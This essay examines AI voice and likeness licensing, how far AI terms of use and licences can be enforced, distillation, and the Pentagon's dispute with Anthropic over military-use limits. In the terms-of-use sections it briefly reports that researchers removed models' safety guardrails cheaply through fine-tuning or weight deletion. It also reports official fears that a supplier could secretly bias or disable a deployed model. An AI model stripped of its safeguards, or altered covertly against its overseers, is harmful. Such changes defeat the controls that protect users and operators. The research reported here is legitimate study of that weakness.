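SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024) set a minimum of $563 for a performer's first hour of recording and $148 for each further half hour. Performers also share at least 3.6 percent of the model's gross revenue, in proportion to the hours of audio each contributed. A performer who recorded for four hours would receive a session fee of at least $1,451. If the finished model contained 1,000 hours of speech and earned $2 million in a year, the performers would divide $72,000 at the minimum rate, and the four-hour performer would get $288. That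 amount would shrink if Ethovox added more voices without increasing its revenue.

A performer would not get rich from the model, but the Ethovox contract gives her union ways to make sure she is paid. The union can inspect Ethovox's books and demand financial guarantees. If Ethovox pays late, penalties build up until they equal the original debt. Ethovox must also get consent for old recordings, from the performer or the estate, and pay at least a one-hour session fee for them. By comparison, the 2026 studio agreement gives actors no such rights over training, and their union only notice and a meeting.

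Ruth cannot withdraw her consent while Ethovox uses the model, which is understandable because it is hard to remove one voice from a trained system. To compensate, the contract gives her a share of revenue for the same period. Her consent lapses if Ethovox sells the model, and revives only if the buyer accepts the same terms and the union approves the buyer "in its complete and sole discretion". The union later got a weaker version of this from the film studios, under which it cannot unreasonably refuse a buyer.

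Even this contract leaves unclear whether the revenue share continues after it expires. It was due to expire on 31 October 2025 unless both sides extended it. Terms that by their nature are meant to outlast the contract do so, and it lists the penalties for late session fees and the dispute procedure as examples, but not the revenue share. An arbitrator would probably find that the payments continue, since the contract promises them for the life of the model, but a performer should not have to rely on that.

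### Why the voice companies signed

No lawsuit seems to have forced the voice start-ups to deal with SAG-AFTRA. They needed people to record for them, and the union's approval helped them recruit performers and advertise themselves as ethical. SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) on the Ethovox deal calls the company's product a "fully consented" model.

Goodwill from a union doesn't guarantee that a voice company will survive. Replica Studios, an Australian company that made synthetic voices for games and films, signed a deal with SAG-AFTRA in January 2024. Fran Drescher, then the union's president, called it "a great example of AI being done right" in the union's announcement. The company closed on 30 June 2025. According to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down*, it blamed a competitive market and its failure to reach a profit, and it was looking for a buyer. Nothing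 shows that the cost of paying actors caused the closure. But the closure does show why actors should care about the clauses on sale and deletion, because a failing voice company may have little to sell except its voices.

These deals are also partly the product of collective bargaining. SAG-AFTRA negotiated the minimum rates and consent rules before any individual performer set a price. In the same Replica announcement, Drescher said that a union contract is the best protection against unauthorised copying for most performers.

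Famous actors don't need that help. Caine's deal with ElevenLabs also put his voice on the company's Iconic Marketplace, where businesses request permission to use well-known voices. At launch, the marketplace offered more than 25 others, including those of the singer Art Garfunkel, the late poet Maya Angelou and the late mathematician Alan Turing. The actor Matthew McConaughey licensed his voice for a Spanish version of his newsletter and also invested an undisclosed amount in the company. ElevenLabs was plainly buying publicity as well as voices, because Caine's participation makes a system that can imitate anyone more respectable.

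### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

Larger companies had less need for a union's approval to start work. At the end of September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes short videos from written descriptions, along with an app that let people insert themselves into the videos. Under its opt-in policy, the system was supposed to show living people only if they had agreed.

The safeguards failed to protect Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*. Sora 2 produced videos with his face and voice without his consent or any payment, and he complained to SAG-AFTRA. The big talent agencies were already angry. United Talent Agency, which represents Cranston, called the use of its clients' likenesses without consent or pay "exploitation, not innovation" (MPR News, 2025), and Creative Artists Agency issued a similar warning.

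On 20 October OpenAI published a joint statement with Cranston, the union, both agencies and the Association of Talent Agents. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reprints it in full. OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations, said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond quickly to complaints. All the signatories supported the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill to ban digital replicas made without permission.

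OpenAI kept its existing rule for living people and promised to enforce it better, but it changed the rule for the dead. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that users had been making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things, and that the company acted only after an outcry from families and an actors' union. It paused videos of King and let estates ask it to block videos of other dead people, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*. Copyrighted characters had also started under an opt-out rule, in which OpenAI blocked them only if a studio objected, but within days the company began moving towards asking permission first.

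The Cranston statement did not involve a sale, but it matters to the market view because an owner can charge for a licence only if they can effectively refuse permission. When anyone could generate Cranston's likeness for free by typing a description, an advertiser had little reason to pay him.

The statement did little to secure that refusal, because OpenAI could rewrite its policy later. Sean Astin, who had succeeded Drescher as union president, said the policy "must be durable" and asked for the protections to become law.

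OpenAI's motives are hard to separate. It may well have regretted the videos, but it also faced performers with rights under California law, agencies that represent much of Hollywood, and studios whose characters it hoped to license.

### Disney's characters

In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year licence that would let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney would show a selection of the videos on its streaming service. It would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price.

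The licence was limited to what Disney owned. It covered animated, masked and creature characters but excluded every actor's face and voice. Han Solo, for example, was available to users only in an animated or illustrated version, because Disney owns the character but not Harrison Ford's face.

Disney could credibly threaten to sue, because it and Universal had already sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 for copyright infringement over pictures of their characters. The major record companies also sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024, and in late 2025 Universal Music and Warner Music settled with Udio and agreed to license music for a new service. In each case, an owner with a strong copyright could give an AI company the choice of taking a licence or defending a lawsuit.

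The Disney deal ended before its terms could be tested. It was still subject to final contracts when Disney announced it, and in March 2026 OpenAI decided to close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the deal would not go ahead and that, according to a source familiar with the situation, no money had been paid. Disney responded politely to the closure and promised to keep working with AI platforms.

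The deal is also poor evidence that licensing reveals what a use is worth. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), OpenAI was to pay entirely in warrants. Their value would have depended on OpenAI's future share price, and Disney was buying a large stake at the same time, so nobody could have worked out a monthly price for Disney's characters from the deal.

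### Does licensing need a legal right first?

Critics of the market view reply that Disney got an offer because it could sue, and that a person without a legal right has nothing to sell. Suppose, for example, the bank thinks copying Ruth's voice without asking carries a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit costing $40,000. Its expected loss is $4,000, so it has no financial reason to pay her $5,000 fee. If the law does not protect her voice at all, the most she can charge is what the bank would lose through bad publicity, plus what her cooperation is worth to it.

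Events in Britain support the critics, because actors there kept asking for a new legal right after winning better contracts, which suggests that the contracts were not enough. UK law stops some false endorsements but gives people no general right to control their own likeness. In September 2026, the actors' union Equity (2026) asked the government to create "personality rights" against unauthorised replicas. British actors won their new contract terms on consent in mid-November, and less than two weeks after news of the deal, Equity repeated its demand in an open letter to the culture secretary. More than 6,000 people signed the letter, including Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet, according to Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports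 that the proposed rights would cover politicians and the public as well as performers.

Supporters of licensing can answer that people often sell things they have no exclusive right to. Ethovox agreed to pay for voices that a right of publicity would probably not cover, because nobody will be able to recognise them in its model. It was paying for studio time, good recordings and a clean reputation. Caine found a buyer even though Britain has no general right of publicity, because ElevenLabs wanted his name and endorsement, which an anonymous imitation could not supply.

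This is true, but it helps fewer people as the technology improves. When a company can clone a voice from a few old interviews, it no longer needs the actor to come to a studio. Caine could still sell his name, but performers without a marketable name would have lost most of what they could offer.

Defenders of licensing have a better reply if they accept that the right has to come first. On this view, a legislature needs to pass only one short rule against copying people without permission, and can leave scope, length and price to the parties. The NO FAKES Act would leave the parties less freedom. They could set the price, but a living adult's licence could last no more than ten years and would be valid only if it included a reasonably specific description of the intended use. Even so, the market can probably settle most of the details for recognisable people. The Narrativ terms show how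 much private parties can work out once both sides accept that the performer may refuse.

The right of publicity works less well for training, because it protects people whom others can recognise, and a foundational model is designed so that nobody can recognise the people in it. Ethovox's performers have a contract with Ethovox, but if a rival trained a similar model on the performers' old audiobooks without permission, the right of publicity would probably give them no claim. They would have to hope that whoever owned the copyright in the recordings chose to sue.

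## The case against relying on use policies and model licences

Someone who opens a chatbot account can only accept the supplier's terms or go elsewhere, whereas Narrativ's performers could turn down an advertiser or ask for more money. The supplier's terms include an acceptable-use policy, which AI companies often present as a safeguard against misuse. In 2024, for example, when a US government agency asked whether openly released models could make areas such as health care and criminal justice less fair, Meta replied, in part, that its Llama 2 policy prohibited specific high-risk uses.

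In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warn policymakers not to take AI terms of use at face value. They argue that US courts might refuse to enforce many of these terms, and that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid.

### What the policies forbid

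The large developers ban many of the same things. On impersonation, OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as of October 2025, restricted the use of a person's "photorealistic image or voice" without consent. Anthropic's policy in early 2026 covered a different deception, barring customers from using its models to trick people into thinking they were talking to a human, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations*, a page on a website that tracks companies' terms.

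In 2024, Anthropic's and Google's policies banned sexually explicit material in general. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* forbids customers to use any of its services to sexualise anyone under 18.

Anthropic's weapons clause names high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons of Mass Destruction Development*, also covers changes that would help a weapon evade detection or medical countermeasures. OpenAI's January 2025 policy simply barred customers from developing or using weapons.

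OpenAI bans face-recognition databases built without the subjects' consent, and real-time remote biometric identification in public places. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* confirms that the company restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring by law enforcement, though a government can try to negotiate limits of its own.

Suppliers revise these lists fairly often. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* reports a new version that took effect on 12 November 2026. The new version clarifies that the prohibitions do not exclude any whole industry, sets up a verification programme for dual-use cybersecurity research, and adds a warning to the penalties a customer may face.

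### How the terms bind a user

US courts make it easy for a website to bind its visitors. In a 2025 case about the fitness company ClassPass, the federal appeals court for the western states sorted online contracts by how the user accepts them. Clicking "I agree" creates a contract, while a link to the terms somewhere on the site does not. A notice near the sign-up button that continuing means accepting the terms may or may not create one. Henderson and Lemley put ChatGPT in this last group, while Anthropic made users accept its terms before they could open an account.

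A person who never signs up for a service may not be bound by its terms. In 2024 Meta lost a claim against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in.

When a customer breaks the policy, the supplier can block the request, close the account or sue. Most suppliers train their models to refuse forbidden requests, but the models refuse only some of them. Henderson and other researchers found that they could produce a version of ChatGPT with no safety guardrails for less than a dollar, using OpenAI's own customisation service. They also found that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice that their suppliers' policies restricted, which suggests that nobody had built safeguards to enforce those clauses.

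Closing an account is simpler. Supporters of Dean Phillips, then a candidate for president, had commissioned an imitation of him that could talk to voters. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer who had used its model to build it.

When their article appeared in 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its use restrictions, despite obvious opportunities. For example, people had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, to make sexual images of real people, which its licence forbids. Henderson and Lemley think the companies probably held back because they might lose. The cost of litigation is a weaker explanation, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world.

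### Why a court might refuse

Software licences normally rely on copyright. Suppose a programmer gives away a chess program for non-commercial use and a company starts selling copies. She can sue for infringement even if the company never agreed to the licence, because copying her code is illegal without her permission, and she gave permission only for non-commercial use.

Henderson and Lemley argue that an AI developer usually has no such copyright, starting with a model's outputs. The U.S. Copyright Office requires a human author, and in 2023 it gave the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The machine chooses the rhymes and the words, so nobody owns the poem. If a user did contribute enough to own part of an output, the copyright would belong to the user, not the developer. Most developers don't claim it anyway, and OpenAI's terms give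 the user any rights the company might have.

Copyright may not protect model weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Engineers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets each number, so the weights may lack a human author. US copyright law also excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights look more like a procedure than a piece of writing.

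A developer could reply that courts protect ordinary software, which also reaches customers as ones and zeros that no human can read. The two scholars answer that those ones and zeros are a translation of code that a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. The distinction is reasonable, but they offer it as a prediction about what courts will do.

The developer probably has a copyright in the software that runs the model, but users can easily switch to other software. It could also argue that the model contains a compressed copy of training data it owns, but authors and publishers are suing AI companies on much the same theory, so the developer would be helping its opponents.

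Without copyright, the developer has to rely on the contract alone. Contract law is state law, and under a rule called pre-emption, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. The reasoning is that Congress deliberately left some material free for everyone to copy, and a company should not be able to reverse that decision by posting terms on a website.

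The regional federal appeals courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the court based in Chicago held that a contract binds only the people who made it, so it is not equivalent to copyright and a court may enforce it. In 2022, the court based in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court treated the claim as an attempt to control copying by contract.

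The social network X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling X users' public posts. In 2024, Judge Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, ruled that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system" over material it did not own.

Copyright law is much more likely to pre-empt some AI terms than others. A ban on using outputs to train a rival model is the most exposed because it mainly restricts copying. It also restricts competition, which gives a court a separate reason to strike it down. A ban on impersonating people protects their privacy and identity, which a court could easily treat as separate from copyright. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing a group that used ChatGPT for a disinformation campaign. OpenAI could argue that it objected to the deception and the damage to its reputation, not to copying. They think such a claim might succeed in some courts. Their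 case against the terms that matter most for safety is therefore weaker than the word "mirage" in their title suggests.

Even a supplier that wins may recover very little, because the harm usually falls on someone else. X could not show that it was injured by the copying of posts that belonged to its users. A supplier could claim damage to its reputation, but would struggle to put a figure on the loss.

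AI companies have a reason to avoid suing over breaches of their use policies and licences. Many of them trained their models on websites whose owners now post "do not train" clauses. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce its own online terms would also strengthen those clauses.

Other federal laws do not fill the gap either. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2021, the main anti-hacking statute has not covered people who merely break the rules of a site they are allowed to use. The Copyright Office decided in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails does not count as breaking a digital lock on copyrighted work.

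### Why they prefer statutes

Henderson and Lemley would be wary of these terms even if courts enforced them all. A company gains more by stopping a competitor than by stopping a harasser, so they expect it to enforce its ban on rival models first. Broad terms can also frighten off honest researchers while doing little to deter criminals. Midjourney, an image generator, once warned users who infringed copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money". Researchers were then testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted pictures, and the company dropped the sentence after they complained.

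The two scholars prefer legislation because it is open to public oversight, but a statute cannot replace everything in a use policy. A supplier, like the studios in their promises about replicas, can set limits that the First Amendment bars a legislature from imposing. For instance, it can refuse to help write hate speech. The scholars accept this as a real drawback of their position.

Critics also object to laws that depend on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires the developer of an image or video generator to make its licensees keep the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled them. If the licence is unenforceable, they argue, the requirement has little more force than a request. This seems too pessimistic about the California law, because the Act itself orders a licensee to stop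 using the system after the developer revokes the licence, so that duty does not rest only on the contract.

### What the same terms do to users

Terms that contain a use policy usually contain many other provisions. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examine the terms of 86 generative AI tools, downloaded between January and May 2025, to find out what users gave up by accepting them.

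| Term | Share of the 86 tools |
| --- | --- |
| The provider, but not the user, may change the terms | 88% |
| The user must cover certain losses of the provider | 87% |
| The user gives up claims for negligence | 85% |
| A limit on the damages a user can recover | 84% |
| Arbitration of users' claims | 55% |
| No class actions | 51% |
| The provider covers some copyright claims against the user | 2% |

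Some of the findings were better than feared. Arbitration clauses were less common than in an earlier survey of online contracts generally, where they appeared in 66 percent. Most of the arbitration clauses in the AI tools' terms also let users take small claims to court. About two-thirds of the tools gave users whatever copyright existed in the outputs.

Critics worry most about a user's duty to cover the provider's losses. Suppose a user asks an image generator for ten pictures and, without her knowing, each resembles a different copyrighted work. The owners sue the provider, and a jury awards $30,000 for each picture, the most US copyright law allows without a finding of wilful infringement. The provider could then demand $300,000 from the user. OpenAI's promise to pay its customers' copyright costs covers business customers and developers who build on its models, but not ordinary ChatGPT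 users.

A company would normally have little to gain from bankrupting its own customers, but Newman and Sawicki argue that an AI company could itself go bankrupt, and its trustee would then have to collect whatever it could for the creditors. They also note that the record industry sued individual music fans for sharing files, and won $1.92 million from one of them over 24 songs. These are fair warnings, but they include no example of an AI company demanding ruinous sums from its customers.

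The harm to the legal system that the paper describes is more likely, because it doesn't require anyone to behave unusually. A person who can recover at most $100, and must claim alone and perhaps in private arbitration, will usually not bother. Courts then decide fewer cases about AI, and legislators see fewer of the rulings that might prompt them to change the law. The paper recommends making the most one-sided terms void and penalising companies that combine several of them. Firms often keep void clauses in their contracts because people obey them anyway.

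The two papers are mostly about different clauses, so this does not necessarily contradict Henderson and Lemley's view that the terms are weak. A ban on certain uses may conflict with copyright law, while an arbitration clause has strong support from the Supreme Court. A supplier's terms may therefore protect the supplier from its customers more than they protect anyone from what those customers do.

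### Closing accounts without a court

Suppliers have a good answer to much of this, because they can close accounts without a judge and on a scale no court could match. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Henderson and Lemley accept that terms are much easier to enforce when the supplier runs the model on its own computers.

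The number of bans shows that Anthropic acts on its policies, but it is not a count of dangerous users, because the company may also penalise people for breaking its general terms of service or for using its products from an unsupported region. Nor does it show how much misuse went unnoticed or how many banned users opened another account.

A ban may also come too late, because closing an account does not withdraw what its owner has already published. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026). The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to fabricate "leaked" documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

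To find such users, a supplier has to monitor conversations that may be confidential. Some users also have no account to close. In October 2024, OpenAI still offered a version of ChatGPT that required no login.

OpenAI can turn a user away because it controls the computers, and it could do so even without a written policy. Customers can learn from the policy what to expect, and it helps the company justify cutting off a business that has paid for a year's access. But the supplier decides whether to enforce the policy, and a member of the public generally can't force it to ban a particular user.

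### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has released a model's weights for download, it cannot enforce its use policy by monitoring requests or cutting off access, because users run the model on their own computers. Users can also remove the safety training, as Henderson and other researchers did by deleting about three percent of a model's weights.

Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to accept its licence, but other people then upload copies elsewhere with the licence altered or missing. Henderson and Lemley say this happens regularly, though they give examples rather than a count. One example is a web demo of Stable Diffusion that displayed no terms, even though the model's developer, Stability AI, ran it.

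The lack of copyright matters most when someone finds an unlabelled copy of the weights. If copyright protected the weights, that person would still need the developer's permission to copy them, and the developer could still insist on its conditions. Without that protection, the person has broken no promise and infringed no right. In 2023, Meta tried to use copyright by sending takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of Llama. It gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

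Licences still influence people who want to stay out of trouble. A large company may obey a legally doubtful clause because winning a lawsuit would cost more than complying, and many AI researchers treat the terms as binding. Licences are unlikely to deter someone who downloads an image generator to make sexual pictures of a neighbour.

In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to create sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's statute against unfair business practices, so it did not depend on whether the operators had accepted a licence.

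### Distillation as a test

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a model stronger than its own, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. In 2023 Stanford researchers built Alpaca this way, by training Meta's Llama on ChatGPT's answers. Alpaca behaved much like ChatGPT at a fraction of the size.

Bans on distillation are a good test of use restrictions because violations harm the suppliers themselves, who have good reason to enforce the bans and plenty of money for lawyers. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 barred customers from using outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic had a similar clause by 2024. Meta, however, dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other models when it released Llama 3.1.

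In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters (2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*). The practice is indeed common and not in itself illegal, and the clearest rule against it is in the American companies' own terms.

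Henderson and Lemley's analysis suggests that suing over OpenAI's terms would be difficult. If a Chinese company's engineers opened accounts, they accepted the terms and probably broke them. If they obtained the answers from a middleman or a public dataset, they may have no contract with OpenAI. A court that followed the Genius ruling could reject the claim in either case, because OpenAI does not own the answers it wants to stop others from copying.

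Damages would be just as hard to determine. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A court would have to choose between those accounts before it could calculate damages.

The American companies are also in an awkward position because they defend their own training on other people's work as fair use. They can answer that a rival with an account made an explicit promise, whereas they mostly collected pages that were open to anyone. That difference is real, but it helps them only against rivals who opened accounts.

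Suppliers can still block accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, but they cannot recover the answers those accounts have already collected. OpenAI had banned the practice more than three years before September 2026, when security agencies made the accusation that brought it to wide attention.

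## Who sets the limits on military use: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic can close the account of an ordinary customer who breaks its use policy, but it had no such power over the US military, which ran the company's AI model, Claude, on secure systems that Anthropic could not see into or switch off. Apart from the law, only a promise in a contract limited what the military did with Claude. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to delete what remained of that promise, and Anthropic refused. Courts have disagreed about whether the government's response was retaliation or self-protection. The case became the fullest test so far of whether a supplier's terms can bind a powerful buyer.

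Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of the two lawsuits, sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than the public gets, allowing work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always banned the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that select and kill people without a human making the decision.

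For two years the bans caused no recorded trouble. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

### "All lawful uses"

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop its restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the buyer use an AI system for anything the law permits. The clause would also cover the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

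Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December until early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. Judge Lin describes the private negotiations as consistently respectful.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of sensitive contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to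 it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this meant that a military supplier could not use Claude even for work unrelated to its military contracts, such as writing adverts.

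Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the following day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close here", but no deal followed.

The government later interpreted the designation much more narrowly in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system. By then, more than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

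### Why the Pentagon objected

The Pentagon holds that a supplier must not restrict lawful military use, because Congress and the Constitution set the limits on the armed forces and an elected president commands them. Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the military's fate. On this view, Anthropic had no authority to add its own rules to the ones that already bind soldiers.

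The bans also raised a practical worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of them. If more armed boats were closing on a warship than its crew could track, the captain might want an AI system to choose which to fire on. That might be lawful, but under Anthropic's terms someone would first have to reach the company by phone.

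Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its use policy and its offer to grant exceptions. The offer may well have been a concession, but a supplier keeps some control when only it can grant exceptions. A military would understandably dislike that.

In his memorandum recommending the designation, Michael also called Claude a "black box" that a hostile company could fill with hidden biases. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war if the company disapproved of how the military was using it.

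### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing how the military runs operations. Similarly, a manufacturer that knows its crane is unstable above ten tonnes can refuse to sell it for lifting twenty, even if lifting twenty is legal.

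Anthropic believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". Agencies can, for instance, buy phone-location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts could follow only a few of the people in those records, but a clause that allows all lawful uses would let an agency use a model to profile all of them.

Anthropic also claimed the right of any seller to turn down a sale. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it found the company's terms unacceptable. This argument is the most persuasive part of Anthropic's case, because a buyer that can buy elsewhere doesn't need to punish a seller for refusing.

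The weapons ban is easier to defend as a product warning than the surveillance ban. The main argument for the weapons ban disappears if Claude becomes reliable enough. The surveillance ban rests largely on a judgement about which powers a government should have over its citizens. On Anthropic's reasoning, a better model would make the problem of surveillance worse by making it more effective.

### OpenAI's agreement

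Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified work. It said it too had red lines: its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But the parts of the contract it published allowed the Pentagon to use its models "for all lawful purposes".

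Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons applied regardless of Pentagon policy, while OpenAI's clause bars its system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not ban autonomous weapons outright.

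OpenAI's first published wording on surveillance also relied on existing law. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI announced an addition that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. The addition expressly covers personal data bought from commercial sources, which addresses much of Anthropic's concern about data brokers. The word "intentionally" could still allow an agency to collect Americans' data while looking for something else.

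| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons |
| How the supplier can check | It cannot see how the military uses the model | It runs the model in the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff involved |

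OpenAI may be better able to enforce its weaker wording. It said it would run the models through the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and have security-cleared employees involved, so it could in principle notice a forbidden use and block it. Anthropic handed over a finished model and could not read the military's prompts. OpenAI also said its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. It said it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms.

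These are OpenAI's descriptions of a contract it published only in part, and much depends on how the unpublished clauses fit with the published ones. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal, dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a challenge under 10 U.S.C. 3252 could go to an ordinary trial court. Anthropic filed that challenge in San Francisco, along with its complaints about the orders of 27 February. Challenges under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

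| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies to | The military's national security systems | Buying across the federal government |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
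| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott while the case went on, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

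Two of the three appeals court judges seemed unconvinced by Anthropic when they heard its attempt to block the US supply-risk label on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Anthropic's model "might not work in ways the government wants", and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

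### The ruling for Anthropic

In her judgment of 27 August, Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. Congress wrote the statute to deal with covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a military network, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its case rested only on its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. She reasoned that if distrust of a stubborn supplier were enough, the limits Congress put in the statute would have no effect.

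Anthropic showed that a model does not change once the military has installed it, and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before approving. This evidence refuted the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael had called interference during an operation reasonably likely. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk of tampering with future versions.

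The Pentagon also skipped steps that the law requires. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The Secretary must explain to Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his letters. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation was dated 2 March, one business day after he announced it.

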